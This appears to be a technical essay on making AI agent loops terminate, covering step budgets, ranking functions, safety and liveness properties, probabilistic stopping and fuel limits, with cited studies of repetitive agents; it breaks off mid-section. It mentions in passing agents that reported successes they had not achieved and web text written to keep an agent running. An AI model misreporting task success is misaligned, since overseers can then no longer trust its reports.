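# Making AI Agent Loops Stop Whatever the Model Outputs

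## What an agent loop is and what it means for it to stop

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent is a language model together with a second program, which reads the model's output, carries out any action requested there (running a command, searching the web, editing a file), adds the outcome to the text and calls the model again. Engineers call this cycle the agent loop. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Bolin (2026) places it "at the heart of every AI agent". Companies use these agents to write software and answer customers' questions.

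The simplest agent loop stops when the model produces an output that requests no further action, but nothing in the surrounding program makes the model produce one. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists what can happen when no effective limit covers the loop: the bill for model calls rises, the model service has less capacity for other users, the stored conversation keeps growing, and the agent repeats actions that affect the outside world.

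### The loop and its parts

A working agent needs little more than this:

```
def run_agent(task):
    messages = [instructions, task]
    while True:
        output = call_model(messages)
        messages.append(output)
        if output.tool_call is None:
            return output.text
        result = run_tool(output.tool_call)
        messages.append(result)
```

The model is whatever `call_model` calls. The rest of the listing is part of the scaffold, the ordinary program around the model. A tool is an action the scaffold can perform, and a tool call is the part of an output that names a tool and supplies its inputs. A step is one pass through the `while` loop, made up of one model call and any action that follows from it. A run is everything from the start of `run_agent` to its return.

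Many authors call the scaffold the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as the execution system around the model and includes deciding when execution may stop among its jobs. The nine lines above leave that decision to the model's output, and so do widely used systems. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation of a kit for building agents on Claude models, lists "No limit" as the default for both the maximum number of passes and the maximum spend. Robots can run on the same design. In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), a response without a tool call ends the robot's task, as it does for a coding agent, but the scaffold accepts only one tool call per step because the consequences of physical actions are hard to predict.

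Companies use the word "turn" differently. Bolin uses it for everything from the user's message to the agent's reply, which may include hundreds of tool calls, while Anthropic uses it for a single step. In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to fix failing tests in one file. In the first step, the model outputs a call to run the tests, and three fail. The agent reads two files in the second step, edits one of them and reruns the tests in the third, and produces only a closing message in the fourth, which ends the run. Anthropic's setting for the maximum number of turns counts only steps that use tools, so the fourth step doesn't count, and a maximum of two would have stopped this run before the edit.

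Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which code written beforehand fixes the path, from agents, in which the model directs the process as it goes. A workflow that drafts a text and then translates it ends after two model calls. Anthropic recommends agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, and says developers commonly give agents a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of iterations.

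### States and transitions

A run of the minimal loop is always in one of three states: the scaffold is calling the model, the scaffold is running a tool, or the run has ended. The table lists the transitions between these states, plus one transition that exists only when the scaffold counts steps.

| From | To | Condition | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling the model | Running a tool | The output contains a tool call | The model's output |
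| Calling the model | Ended | The output contains no tool call | The model's output |
| Running a tool | Calling the model | The tool has returned a result | The scaffold's code, the same way every time |
| Running a tool | Ended | The step count has reached its limit | The scaffold's code (only with a step budget) |

In the minimal loop, the scaffold's code fixes only one transition, which leads back to the model. Whether the loop ends depends on what the model outputs, so unless something prevents a tool call in every output, the loop could run forever. In the fourth row, the scaffold has its own exit. OpenAI's *Running agents*, the documentation for its agent-building kit, describes such an exit. The loop repeats after every tool call and every handoff to another agent, but once it exceeds the maximum number of turns, the program raises an error and stops.

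*Metis* (2026), which describes a runtime for software agents, writes the same loop as an equation. Let $H_t$ be the stored history at step $t$ and $B_t$ the model's output at that step. $C$ is a component that may shorten the history, $D$ is the component that runs permitted tools and returns their results, and $\oplus$ appends one list to another. Then

$$H_{t+1} = \begin{cases} C(H_t) \oplus B_t & \text{if } B_t \text{ contains no tool call} \\ C(H_t) \oplus B_t \oplus D(B_t) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

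The first case ends the run and the second leads to another step. No quantity in the equation has to fall as $t$ grows. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (fragments of words) that a single call can handle, but this limit need not end the run because $C$ can shorten the history before it fills the window. Bolin explains that Codex does this automatically once a conversation passes a set length.

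Loops like this one appear in published code. Hou and colleagues found one in the open-source project bisheng, inside a function that looks from the outside like a single request to a model, where a reviewer would not look for an agent. Its outer loop continues as long as the model's reply gives "tool_calls" as the reason it finished. The `break` statement inside exits only the inner loop over the tool calls. In the code as printed, if the first call in a reply names any tool other than web search, the function sends the model the same messages again. The function sets no maximum number of calls and no time limit.

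### Termination and bounded termination

A loop terminates if every possible run of it ends after finitely many steps. It has bounded termination if every possible run ends within a number of steps that someone can state before the run starts. Two short programs show the difference:

```
n = read_number(call_model("How many steps do you need?"))
while n > 0:
    do_step(); n = n - 1
```

```
n = 20
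while n > 0:
    do_step(); n = n - 1
```

Suppose that every call returns, that `do_step` cannot change `n`, and that `read_number` gives 0 when the reply contains no number. Both programs then end on every run, because `n` starts at a finite value and drops by one each time. The second program takes at most 20 steps. In the first, the number of steps depends on the number in the reply. If nothing caps the reply's length, that number can exceed any bound chosen in advance, so the first program terminates but does not have bounded termination.

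Capping the reply's length changes the formal answer but makes little practical difference. With at most 1,000 digits, the first program ends within $10^{1000}$ steps, a bound too large to be useful. By König's lemma, if every step has finitely many possible outcomes and no run goes on forever, then there is a longest run. Models choose tokens from a finite vocabulary, so once the scaffold caps the length of outputs and tool results, a loop that always terminates also has a maximum length. Finding that maximum may require trying every possible output. In practice, a loop needs a stated bound that is small enough to accept.

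*$\lambda_A$* (2026), which defines a small formal language for composing agents, proves bounded termination for a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. With the setting `maxSteps: n`, such an agent finishes within $n$ iterations whether or not the model ever signals that it is done, provided each model call and each tool call returns. The paper calculates that 20 steps at $0.01 per call cost at most $0.20. This limit holds only if no call costs more than a cent, and later calls may cost more because the scaffold sends the accumulated conversation with each call.

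*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that an operator who has to authorise a run needs a figure for how much work it will do, calculated beforehand from quantities already in the configuration. The paper studies networks of loops in which a failure late in the work can cause an earlier part to be redone. For some models of such networks, a general procedure can determine whether a given network halts, but the result doesn't tell the operator how much work the network will do first.

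Neither kind of ending shows whether the task is done. In Bolin's account, even an ordinary Codex run may end with a question to the user. Bhardwaj and colleagues define end states that separate stopping from finishing the task. Their loop repeats an attempt at the work until an independent check passes it or the budget runs out, and it has five end states: DONE when the check passes, HALT when the budget runs out without a pass, PAUSE when a required approval is missing, KILLED when someone uses the kill switch, and ERROR when the check could not reach a verdict. Only DONE is a claim about the work. HALT is a case of exhaustion, which means the run ended because it reached a limit.

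### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists who prove things about running programs distinguish two sorts of property. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction precise. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of program states (a program that ends simply repeats its last state for ever) and a property as a set of such sequences. $P$ is a safety property if every execution outside $P$ goes wrong at some identifiable point and no continuation can put it right:

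$$\forall \sigma \notin P \;\; \exists i \;\; \forall \beta : \;\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the execution $\sigma$, and $\beta$ is any way of continuing. $P$ is a liveness property if every finite beginning $\alpha$ can still turn out well:

$$\forall \alpha \;\; \exists \beta : \;\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

Termination is one of Alpern and Schneider's examples of liveness. An agent that has taken 10,000 steps may still finish on the next one, so observing a run for any finite number of steps can't refute the claim that it will end. "The run never takes more than 20 steps" is a safety property, because starting step 21 violates it and nothing later can undo the violation. Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the requirement that an agent finish with correct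 work combines the safety property "the run never ends with wrong work" with the liveness property "the run ends".

The distinction determines what a scaffold can enforce during a run. Fifteen years later, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider examined monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor can use only the steps taken so far, so it can act only on a violation that shows within a finite time. A run that will never end shows no violation at any particular step.

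A step budget gets round this by enforcing a stricter rule than termination. Schneider notes that a monitor for a stricter rule also enforces every looser rule that follows from it. If each step ends, a run that never exceeds 20 steps must end, so a monitor that refuses the 21st step also enforces termination. The condition is necessary because a run stuck forever in its third step never exceeds 20 steps either. The stricter rule also forbids some harmless executions, including a run that would have finished properly at step 21. In Schneider's limiting case the rule forbids every execution, as a budget of zero steps would for an agent loop.

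Schneider's argument makes two assumptions that an agent's scaffold can easily violate. First, the monitor must have enough control over the program to stop it. A scaffold has that control between steps, when it can decline to call the model again, but may lack it while waiting for a reply. Second, the program must not be able to tamper with the monitor. If the scaffold keeps its step count in a file that one of the agent's tools can write to, the limit depends on the model's output.

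Schneider considers a rule that nobody may go without a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. The rule is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program is halted. When he changes the unit from seconds to execution steps, the rule becomes enforceable. By the same reasoning, a scaffold can enforce a limit of 20 steps exactly, but a run may exceed a limit of ten minutes before the scaffold detects it. Overshoot is the time or money a run uses beyond a limit before the scaffold detects that the limit has been passed.

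Schneider's theorem covers monitors but not methods that analyse a program's text before it runs, and these methods can also prove liveness. Alpern and Schneider observe that liveness proofs rest on a well-foundedness argument. For a loop, this means finding a ranking function, a measure of the program's state that falls at every step and cannot fall forever.

### The halting problem

Readers who know some theory may object that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Alan Turing proved this in 1936. Suppose a procedure `halts(p, x)` always answered correctly whether program `p` halts on input `x`. One could then write a program that takes `p`, calls `halts(p, p)`, loops forever if the answer is yes, and stops if the answer is no. Given its own text as input, this program would halt if and only if it did not halt, so no such procedure can exist.

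The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove that a particular program ends. The second of the two short programs above needs only a one-line proof. Someone writing a scaffold can choose a program whose end is easy to prove. A reviewer doesn't have that choice, and may reasonably ask the author for the proof instead of trying to reconstruct it.

Turing's result does apply to one part of the loop, the tools that run shell commands. The model's output can start any program through such a tool, and no scaffold can tell in every case whether that program will finish. The scaffold therefore has to set a timeout, a limit on elapsed time after which it stops waiting for the program or stops it.

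### The order of the work

Any claim that a loop stops depends on what we assume about the model, so that assumption comes first. The most cautious is the arbitrary-output assumption, under which any output the model can emit may follow any other. Next comes the proof for a single loop, and then the sum over loops that contain other loops, as when an agent starts further agents or a failed check sends finished work back. These arguments count steps, so each step needs its own limit on time and cost. The operator can then choose the limits, and someone has to read the code to check that it enforces them on every path. The last question is what harm a run can do within its limits, since an agent can delete the wrong files in its first step.

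## Why the model's behaviour cannot prove that the loop stops

A proof that every run of the minimal loop ends would have to show that an output without a tool call always arrives. Under the arbitrary-output assumption nobody can show this, because it is false:

1. The scaffold ends the run only when an output contains no tool call.
2. Any output the model can emit may follow any output, including itself. This is the arbitrary-output assumption.
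3. The model can emit at least one output that contains a tool call.
4. From 2 and 3, an output with a tool call may follow itself at every step.
5. From 1 and 4, one possible run consists of tool calls for ever, and it never ends.
6. A loop terminates only if every possible run ends, so this loop does not terminate.

Changing the exit signal does not guarantee that the loop stops. Some scaffolds wait for an agreed phrase or a call to a tool named "done", and others ask a second model whether the work is finished. In each case the exit depends on a model's output, and the model may never give the output that ends the loop. An instruction in the prompt to stop after ten steps may change what the model tends to output, but the scaffold does not enforce it.

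A proof requires giving up a premise. Without premise 3, the model has no tools. A scaffold could withdraw them after step 20, but that amounts to a step budget. Without premise 1, the scaffold has its own exit. Without premise 2, the proof depends on a fact about the model, and useful facts of this kind are hard to find. "The model eventually stops" only restates the conclusion, and no finite set of observations can test it because termination is a liveness property. Tests can refute "The model never makes more than 50 tool calls in a row" but cannot prove it, because no test suite covers every history the model might meet.

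This argument is about which runs are possible, not how common endless runs are. *FAOPs* (2026), which defines an algebra for agent workflows, makes a similarly cautious claim: "a model-driven loop may never reach its intended exit". A sensible scaffold can still let the model end the loop, as long as the loop has another exit. For example, Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a harness that DeepSeek published in August 2026. According to its documentation, the worker declares when the work is complete and no independent evaluator checks the claim, but the harness caps the number of rounds.

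### How often agents fail to stop

Developers train models to finish a task and then stop, and the strongest models mostly finish. In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models up to 100 actions per task in three text-based environments for household chores, navigation and cooking. GPT-6 Astra reached the goal in all 334 tasks. Claude Opus 5 failed only nine tasks, all cooking games, where some actions are irreversible and a mistake can ruin the task even if the model never repeats itself.

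A model with a perfect score can still fail. If the 334 tasks are independent draws from some larger set, a perfect score shows, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate on that set is below about 0.9%. An operator with 10,000 such runs a day could see about 90 failures daily.

Weaker models do much worse under the same cap. Yu and colleagues also tested Jev, a fast, cheap model that picks from a list of permitted actions without writing out its reasoning. On its own, Jev succeeded in 77.6% of the household tasks, 54.0% of the cooking games and 39.0% of the navigation tasks. In one household task, it had to cool a tomato and put it in the microwave. It put the tomato in uncooled, then kept examining, opening and closing the microwave until the cap of 100 actions ended the run. In a second attempt, the researchers' program handed control to a language model when Jev was about to repeat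 the same action in the same situation for the third time. The language model opened the microwave and took out the tomato, and Jev then finished the task at step 34.

Most other measurements count repeated actions, which researchers can detect in a finished record. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counted coding runs in which an agent repeated an earlier tool call with the same inputs and got the same result. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), on testing agents for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity threats, counted only identical calls in at least three consecutive turns. *BrowserForge* (2026) sorted 100 runs of a small web-browsing agent by outcome.

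| Agent | What the researchers counted | Share of runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, full history | At least one repeated call with the same result | 29.0% | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, summarised history | The same | 57.3% | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, full history | The same | 34.0% | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, shortened history | The same | 47.1% to 64.4%, by method | Chen and colleagues |
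| "Model F" | Identical calls in three or more consecutive turns | 12.4% | *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* |
| "Model E" | The same | 28.9% | *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* |
| BrowserForge-4B | Repeated clicks, back-navigation or scrolling as the main outcome | 71% | *BrowserForge* |

These figures overstate how often agents fail to stop, because an agent that repeats itself often stops later. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found repeated steps in 71% of Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones, so repetition can be part of ordinary exploration. Model F often repeated itself shortly before giving up, which ended the run. In the browsing study, only 11 of 100 runs ended cleanly, but the model had four billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

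*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,642 records of multi-agent systems, using a language model to label the failures. Failure to recognise that the task was complete made up 12.4% of the labelled failures, and step repetition 15.7%. These are shares of failures, not of runs, and the models were of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a 2026 study of embodied agents by another team, led by Chen. In that study, systems that reached the goal state about equally often differed by up to 19.7 percentage points in measured success, because some agents reached the goal without recognising or reporting it and others reported a success they had not achieved.

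None of the capped experiments could have observed an endless run. Chen and colleagues allowed 30 rounds, the browsing agent had 30 steps, and Yu and colleagues allowed 100 actions. The experiments measured how often agents were still running when the scaffold stopped them, or how often agents wasted steps before then.

Better training lowers the rates. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the action that had eventually broken a repetition over the repeated action. The share of runs with a repetition fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, while task success rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. This is a large gain for an operator who pays by the step. The gain doesn't affect the six-line argument, because premise 2 concerns what the model can output, and the trained model still sometimes repeats itself.

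### Finite contexts and deterministic models

The context window ends a run only if the scaffold never shortens the conversation, every step adds at least one token, and the scaffold exits when the model service rejects a request as too long. Under these conditions, a window of 200,000 tokens allows at most 200,000 steps. If each step adds 500 tokens, the run ends after 400 steps. Even that is expensive, because the scaffold resends the conversation at each step and the model reads about 40 million tokens in total. The limit also depends on the scaffold exiting when it gets the error. If it catches the error and sends the same request again, it gets the same error again, without end.

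Most long-running agents avoid the error by compaction, which replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. In Chen and colleagues' standard setting, the scaffold compacts the history once it passes 4,096 tokens. It keeps the instructions, the task and the six most recent messages, and asks the model to summarise the rest. Compaction also makes repetition more likely. To find out why, Chen and colleagues reconstructed 300 points in runs just after compaction and sampled Qwen3-8B's next action with and without the record of its latest tool call. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and in 48.8% without it. Better summaries helped little, and even those that kept an explicit list of past actions left repetitions in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs.

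Another objection is that a deterministic run must either halt or cycle. Many services let a developer switch off random sampling, so that the model always emits its most likely output. Suppose the tools are deterministic too, and the context contains everything relevant to the next step. Each context $x_t$ then determines the next one, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$. If there are $N$ possible contexts, a run that has not stopped within $N$ steps must have visited some context twice, and it will repeat the steps between those two visits for ever.

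The pigeonhole argument is correct but doesn't tell us which of the two will happen. Nor does it help to wait and see. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens, $N$ is about $10^{500{,}000}$. A scaffold could stop the run at the first exact recurrence, and under these assumptions it would never cut off a run that was going to finish, but this is again an exit in the scaffold. (Rules that stop a run when recent steps merely look similar are a matter for the choice of limits.)

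Real tools also break the assumptions. A tool that reports the time returns something new on every call, and an agent that appends a line to a file at each step changes state outside the context, which can grow without limit. Such a run may never halt or cycle. The run-level figures for Qwen3-8B in the table, which come from runs without random sampling, show that determinism also offers little protection in practice.

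### Giving the model a probability of stopping

The arbitrary-output assumption treats an output that occurs once in a billion steps like one that occurs at every other step. Someone with data on a model may reasonably prefer to work with probabilities. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened before, the model stops with probability $p$. The number of steps $T$ then has a geometric distribution:

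$$P(T > n) = (1-p)^n, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{p}$$

If a run has an independent probability $p = 0.05$ of stopping at each step, the mean length is 20 steps and half of all runs end within 14. But $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$, so about 0.6% of runs pass 100 steps. The share of longer runs doesn't fall below one in a million until step 270. The probability of an endless run is zero, which is called almost-sure termination. This is a weaker claim than termination, and it gives no maximum number of steps that holds for every run.

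Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, prove a more general version. They study agents that share information through pairwise calls, with a program called the Guard that permits or rejects each call a model proposes. Their theorem uses a ranking function $\rho$ that assigns each state a whole number from 0 to $B$, where 0 means that the goal has been reached. It makes three assumptions:

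- In every unfinished state, some permitted action lowers the rank whatever its outcome.
- After every possible history, the model chooses that action at the next step with probability at least $\varepsilon > 0$.
- No other permitted action raises the rank, and neither does a rejected proposal.

If the run starts in state $x_0$ and $T$ is the step at which the rank reaches 0, then

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \le \frac{\rho(x_0)}{\varepsilon} \le \frac{B}{\varepsilon}$$

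Each step has a chance of at least $\varepsilon$ of lowering the rank, so the expected wait for the next drop is at most $1/\varepsilon$ steps. The rank never rises, so at most $\rho(x_0)$ drops are needed, and the expected waits add up to at most $\rho(x_0)/\varepsilon$ steps. For the minimal agent loop, the rank can be 1 during the run and 0 afterwards, and an output without a tool call lowers it. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the theorem gives a mean of at most 20 steps, as before.

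With a larger rank, the theorem can account for progress on the task, but its assumptions become harder to meet. Suppose a coding agent starts with five failing tests, the rank is the number still failing, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The bound is then 50 steps. It holds only if the agent always has an edit available that is certain to fix a test, and no edit ever breaks a passing test. Few software projects meet both conditions. Nasiri and colleagues decline to state a general bound for language-model agents.

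The hardest assumption to check is that the chance of stopping holds after every history. An operator who finds that 5% of all steps end a run has measured an average over the histories that happened to occur. The chance can be far lower after particular histories, and the ones that matter are those a stuck agent produces. Chen and colleagues froze 250 runs at points where Qwen3-8B had repeated itself and recorded its most likely next action. That action was a call to finish the task at only nine points (3.6%). Without random sampling, the model therefore had no chance of finishing at the next step at the other 241, though it might have finished later, once new messages had changed the context. The training that reduced repetition raised the share to 24.0%.

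A single state from which the run can't escape is enough to ruin the mean. Suppose that at each step the agent stops with probability 0.05 and enters such a state with probability 0.001. The chance that it gets stuck before it stops is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.05} \approx 0.02$$

About one run in 50 never ends, so $T$ is infinite with positive probability and $\mathbb{E}[T] = \infty$. The other runs end after about 20 steps on average, so an operator who looks only at completed runs sees nothing wrong. If the stuck agent instead has a one-in-a-million chance of stopping at each step, the mean is finite but still close to 20,000 steps.

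The best defence of the probabilistic approach relies on random sampling. A language model assigns a positive probability to every token, so after any history there is a positive chance of an output without a tool call. There are finitely many contexts, so the smallest of these chances is a positive number $\varepsilon$, and the run ends with probability one. But nobody knows the value of $\varepsilon$, and if it were $10^{-12}$, the theorem's upper bound on the mean would be a trillion steps. Common sampling settings also discard unlikely tokens before the draw, which sets their probability to exactly zero.

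### What the arbitrary-output assumption costs

Assuming that the model can output anything is safe, even though any real model will never produce some sequences of outputs. The assumption only adds possible runs to the real ones, so if every run in the larger set ends, every real run does too. Computer scientists treat programs with unresolved choices the same way, by proving properties that hold whichever choice the machine makes. A loop that could run forever under this assumption may still end every time anyone runs it.

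A proof that allows every model output still holds when the model or its inputs change. Companies replace models every few months, and the stopping rate measured for one model may not hold for the next, or even for the same model after compaction. An agent that reads web pages also takes in text written by strangers, some of whom may want to keep it running. A rate measured on harmless inputs does not cover that text, but the proof does because it makes no assumption about how the model responds.

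"Every output" includes those the scaffold cannot parse as an action, which made up 14.8% of the untrained model's outputs at the 250 frozen points. If the scaffold responds to such an output by asking again without counting the attempt as a step, it creates a second loop inside the first, which could run forever under the arbitrary-output assumption. The assumption covers only the content of outputs, so each model call still needs its own time limit.

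An operator who assumes the model may output anything cannot use what is known about the model. If typical runs take 20 steps and the scaffold allows 100, the operator must take 100 as the worst case and cannot argue for a smaller number. The assumption also cannot show that the task gets done. *FAOPs* requires every loop in a bounded workflow to have a maximum number of iterations, and an exhausted loop to lead to bounded handling or an explicit failure, but it states that the bound "does not promise successful completion". Bhardwaj and colleagues, who assume nothing about the worker, likewise leave a gate, their independent check outside the model's control, to judge the work.

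A cap also cuts off runs that might have succeeded with more time. In the browsing study, 8 of the 100 runs used up their 30 steps while still making plausible progress, and they counted as failures. A sensible operator proves that the loop stops by assuming the model could output anything, then uses measured rates to decide how often to accept such cutoffs and sets the cap accordingly.

### Whether a counter settles the matter

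Making a single loop stop is largely trivial, because a programmer can add a counter. The proof is an induction on the counter, and Bhardwaj and colleagues cover it in one sentence. But a developer who trusts the model to stop has no reason to keep the counter, and some remove it. Hou and colleagues note that LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, supplies a maximum number of iterations and warns that disabling it may cause infinite loops.

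The counter must be out of reach of the agent's tools and on a path that every step takes, including steps with unreadable outputs and rejected actions. A limit can be written down without being enforced. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six such cases when they checked their own work on bounded loops.

Counters can also undo one another. Suppose one agent writes a program and another writes its tests, each with a fixed number of attempts. When the tests fail, the scaffold sends the program back for repair and restores the attempts already used, so the number remaining, which was supposed to fall, goes up again. Giving each agent its own limit on repairs does not help because, as Bhardwaj and colleagues point out, two parts of such a system can then repair each other forever while both counters still show attempts remaining.

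## Proving that a single loop stops

A counter ends a loop because it falls at every step and cannot fall forever. The money left, the tokens left or the number of files still to process can be used the same way. But a quantity can fall at every step and never reach zero, as in the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the proof also depends on which values the quantity can take.

### Well-founded orders and ranking functions

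An order is well-founded if no sequence can descend in it forever. Formally, every non-empty subset must have a minimal element, one with nothing else in the subset below it. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual order is well-founded on the whole numbers from 0 upwards but not on the fractions or the real numbers. For example, the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on have no smallest member.

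A ranking function gives each state of a program a value from a well-founded set, and the value must fall at every step. If $s \to s'$ means that one step can take the program from state $s$ to state $s'$, the condition on a ranking function $f$ is

$$s \to s' \;\Rightarrow\; f(s') < f(s)$$

An endless run would make the value of $f$ decrease forever, which is impossible, so every run ends. When the values are whole numbers, each step lowers $f$ by at least one, so a run that starts in state $s_0$ takes at most $f(s_0)$ steps. Such a function gives bounded termination if $f(s_0)$ can be computed before the run starts.

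Alan Turing used this method in June 1949, thirteen years after his theorem on the halting problem. His three-page paper *Checking a Large Routine* verifies a program that computes a factorial by repeated addition. Wiedijk's *A large routine* explains that Turing used invariants (statements that hold whenever the program reaches a given point) to prove the result correct, and a falling quantity to prove that the program ends. Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* rewrites the program for a tool that checks such proofs by machine. It uses $n - r$ as the falling quantity for the outer loop, where $r$ counts up from 0 to $n$. Robert Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967) turned the idea into a general method. It represents programs as flowcharts, attaches functions with well-ordered values to points in them, and requires the value to fall whenever the program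 passes from one point to the next.

Turing's program has only one possible next state at each step. An agent loop has many, because any of the model's possible outputs may come next and a tool may return almost anything. The arrow in the condition covers all of them, so $f$ has to fall after every output that doesn't end the run. Developers tend to check this for a well-formed tool call but forget to check it for an empty output, an output the scaffold cannot parse, a call to a tool that doesn't exist, an action that the permission rules block, or a reply that declines the task without ending the run. The number of tasks left is not a ranking function on its own, because an output that completes no task leaves it unchanged.

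### A step counter

The simplest ranking function for an agent loop is the number of steps left:

```
def run_agent(task, max_steps):
    messages = [instructions, task]
    steps = 0
    while steps < max_steps:
        steps = steps + 1
        output = call_model(messages)
        messages.append(output)
        if output.is_final:
            return output.text
        messages.append(respond(output))
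    return EXHAUSTED
```

Here `respond` runs the requested tool, or returns an error message if the output is empty, is unreadable or contains a request the scaffold doesn't allow. The ranking function is `max_steps - steps`. The line that raises `steps` comes before the model call, so the function has already decreased when the output arrives, and the same argument covers every output. If a developer moved that line into the branch that runs a tool, the proof would have to cover each kind of output separately, and it would probably fail for empty output.

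*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an agent that translates mathematics into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Its published loop is of the safe kind because the model call is inside a `for` loop that runs from 1 to a fixed maximum. A message that neither calls a tool nor declares success matches no condition in the loop body, so it uses up a step and the program goes on to the next number.

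Bhardwaj and colleagues prove the result for their own loop, in which a worker makes an attempt and an independent gate then judges it, up to a maximum of $m$ attempts. Write $k_t$ for the value of the counter after $t$ passes through the loop. The claim is that $k_t = t$:

1. Before the first pass the counter is 0, so $k_0 = 0$.
2. Suppose $k_t = t$. If $t \ge m$, the condition at the top of the loop fails and the run ends.
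3. If $t < m$, the pass adds one to the counter and no other line changes it, so $k_{t+1} = t + 1$.
4. The condition therefore fails after $m$ passes at the latest, and the loop body runs at most $m$ times.

The loop has other exits, such as when the gate passes the work or the worker has altered a protected file, but these can only shorten the run. The proof assumes nothing about the worker or the gate except that each call to them returns, so each call needs its own time limit.

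Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested whether runs reach the bound. They planted between 1 and 16 defective records in a dataset and used a worker that repaired one record per attempt, with a limit of ten attempts. With up to ten defects, the number of attempts equalled the number of defects. With 12 and 16 defects, the run stopped after ten attempts. The worker was an ordinary deterministic program, so this tested the counter, not an agent.

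A counter can also guarantee that a loop stops when its intended stopping rule has no proof. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) describes a loop that produces successive drafts and measures the distance in meaning between them. The researchers dropped an earlier claim that the drafts draw closer together over the rounds, and now only conjecture that the distance does not grow on average. Their termination theorem instead relies on a round counter and a failsafe that no other setting can switch off. It holds for any sequence of drafts, including one written by an adversary.

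### Fuel

Steps can differ greatly in cost, and an operator may prefer to limit what the run consumes. Fuel is a finite quantity that every step uses up by at least a fixed minimum. Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, prove termination this way for an agent that answers questions by searching. The agent has a budget of $B_{\text{tool}}$ tool calls and a budget of $B_{\text{tok}}$ output tokens. The lemma assumes that no action adds to either budget, and that whenever the loop continues, at least one of the two has fallen by at least $\zeta > 0$. Let $S_t$ be the sum of what remains in both budgets after $t$ steps. Then

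$$S_{t+1} \le S_t - \zeta, \qquad S_0 = B_{\text{tool}} + B_{\text{tok}}$$

and since the sum cannot go below zero while the loop continues, the number of steps is at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{B_{\text{tool}} + B_{\text{tok}}}{\zeta} \right\rceil$$

Fang and colleagues add tool calls and tokens together only for bookkeeping, and the sum is not a cost in the ordinary sense. The resulting bound can be very loose. For their largest budget, three tool calls and 500 tokens, the lemma gives a bound of 503 steps when $\zeta = 1$. In their runs with the model Qwen3-32B at that budget, the agent used about two tool calls and a little under 200 tokens per question.

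Measuring each budget in its own units gives a tighter figure. Suppose every step either makes a tool call or produces at least 20 tokens. Then each step lowers the quantity

$$b_{\text{tool}} + \frac{b_{\text{tok}}}{20}$$

by at least 1, where the two $b$'s are the remaining budgets. It starts at $3 + 25 = 28$, so the run takes at most 28 steps.

Fang and colleagues subtract an action's tokens from the balance only after it has run, because nobody knows beforehand how many tokens an output will contain. With five tokens left, an output of 400 tokens takes the balance to −395. The loop ends at that point, so the limit on the number of steps still holds, but the loop has exceeded its token limit by 395 tokens, an excess called overshoot.

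The fixed minimum is essential. Suppose a scaffold has $8 and lets each step spend half of what remains. The steps cost $4, $2, $1, 50 cents and so on, and after $t$ steps the balance is $8/2^t$ dollars. The balance falls at every step but never reaches zero, so the run can go on forever. No positive $\zeta$ fits, because the charges eventually fall below any value we pick. Switching to cheaper models as the money runs low is safe, as long as the cheapest possible step has a fixed price above zero.

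Rounding can create the same problem in practice. If a call costs $0.004 and the scaffold records spending in whole cents, each call adds $0.00, and a budget of $5 never runs out. A scaffold can avoid both problems by counting in small whole units, such as tokens or millionths of a dollar, and charging at least one unit for every step. The remaining fuel is then a whole number, and the usual order on whole numbers is well-founded.

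### Forty files with three tries each

Suppose an agent has to update 40 files to a new version of a library. The scaffold takes the files in order and allows up to three tries for each. Each try is one step, in which the model's output changes the file and the scaffold runs the tests. If the tests pass or the third try fails, the scaffold moves on to the next file and resets the count of tries.

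The number of tries left is not a ranking function, because it goes back up to three with every new file. The number of files left isn't one either, because a failed try can leave it unchanged. The pair of both numbers works. Let $F$ be the number of files left, including the current one, and $T$ the number of tries left for the current file. In the lexicographic order, which works like the order of words in a dictionary, we compare the files first and look at the tries only if the files are equal:

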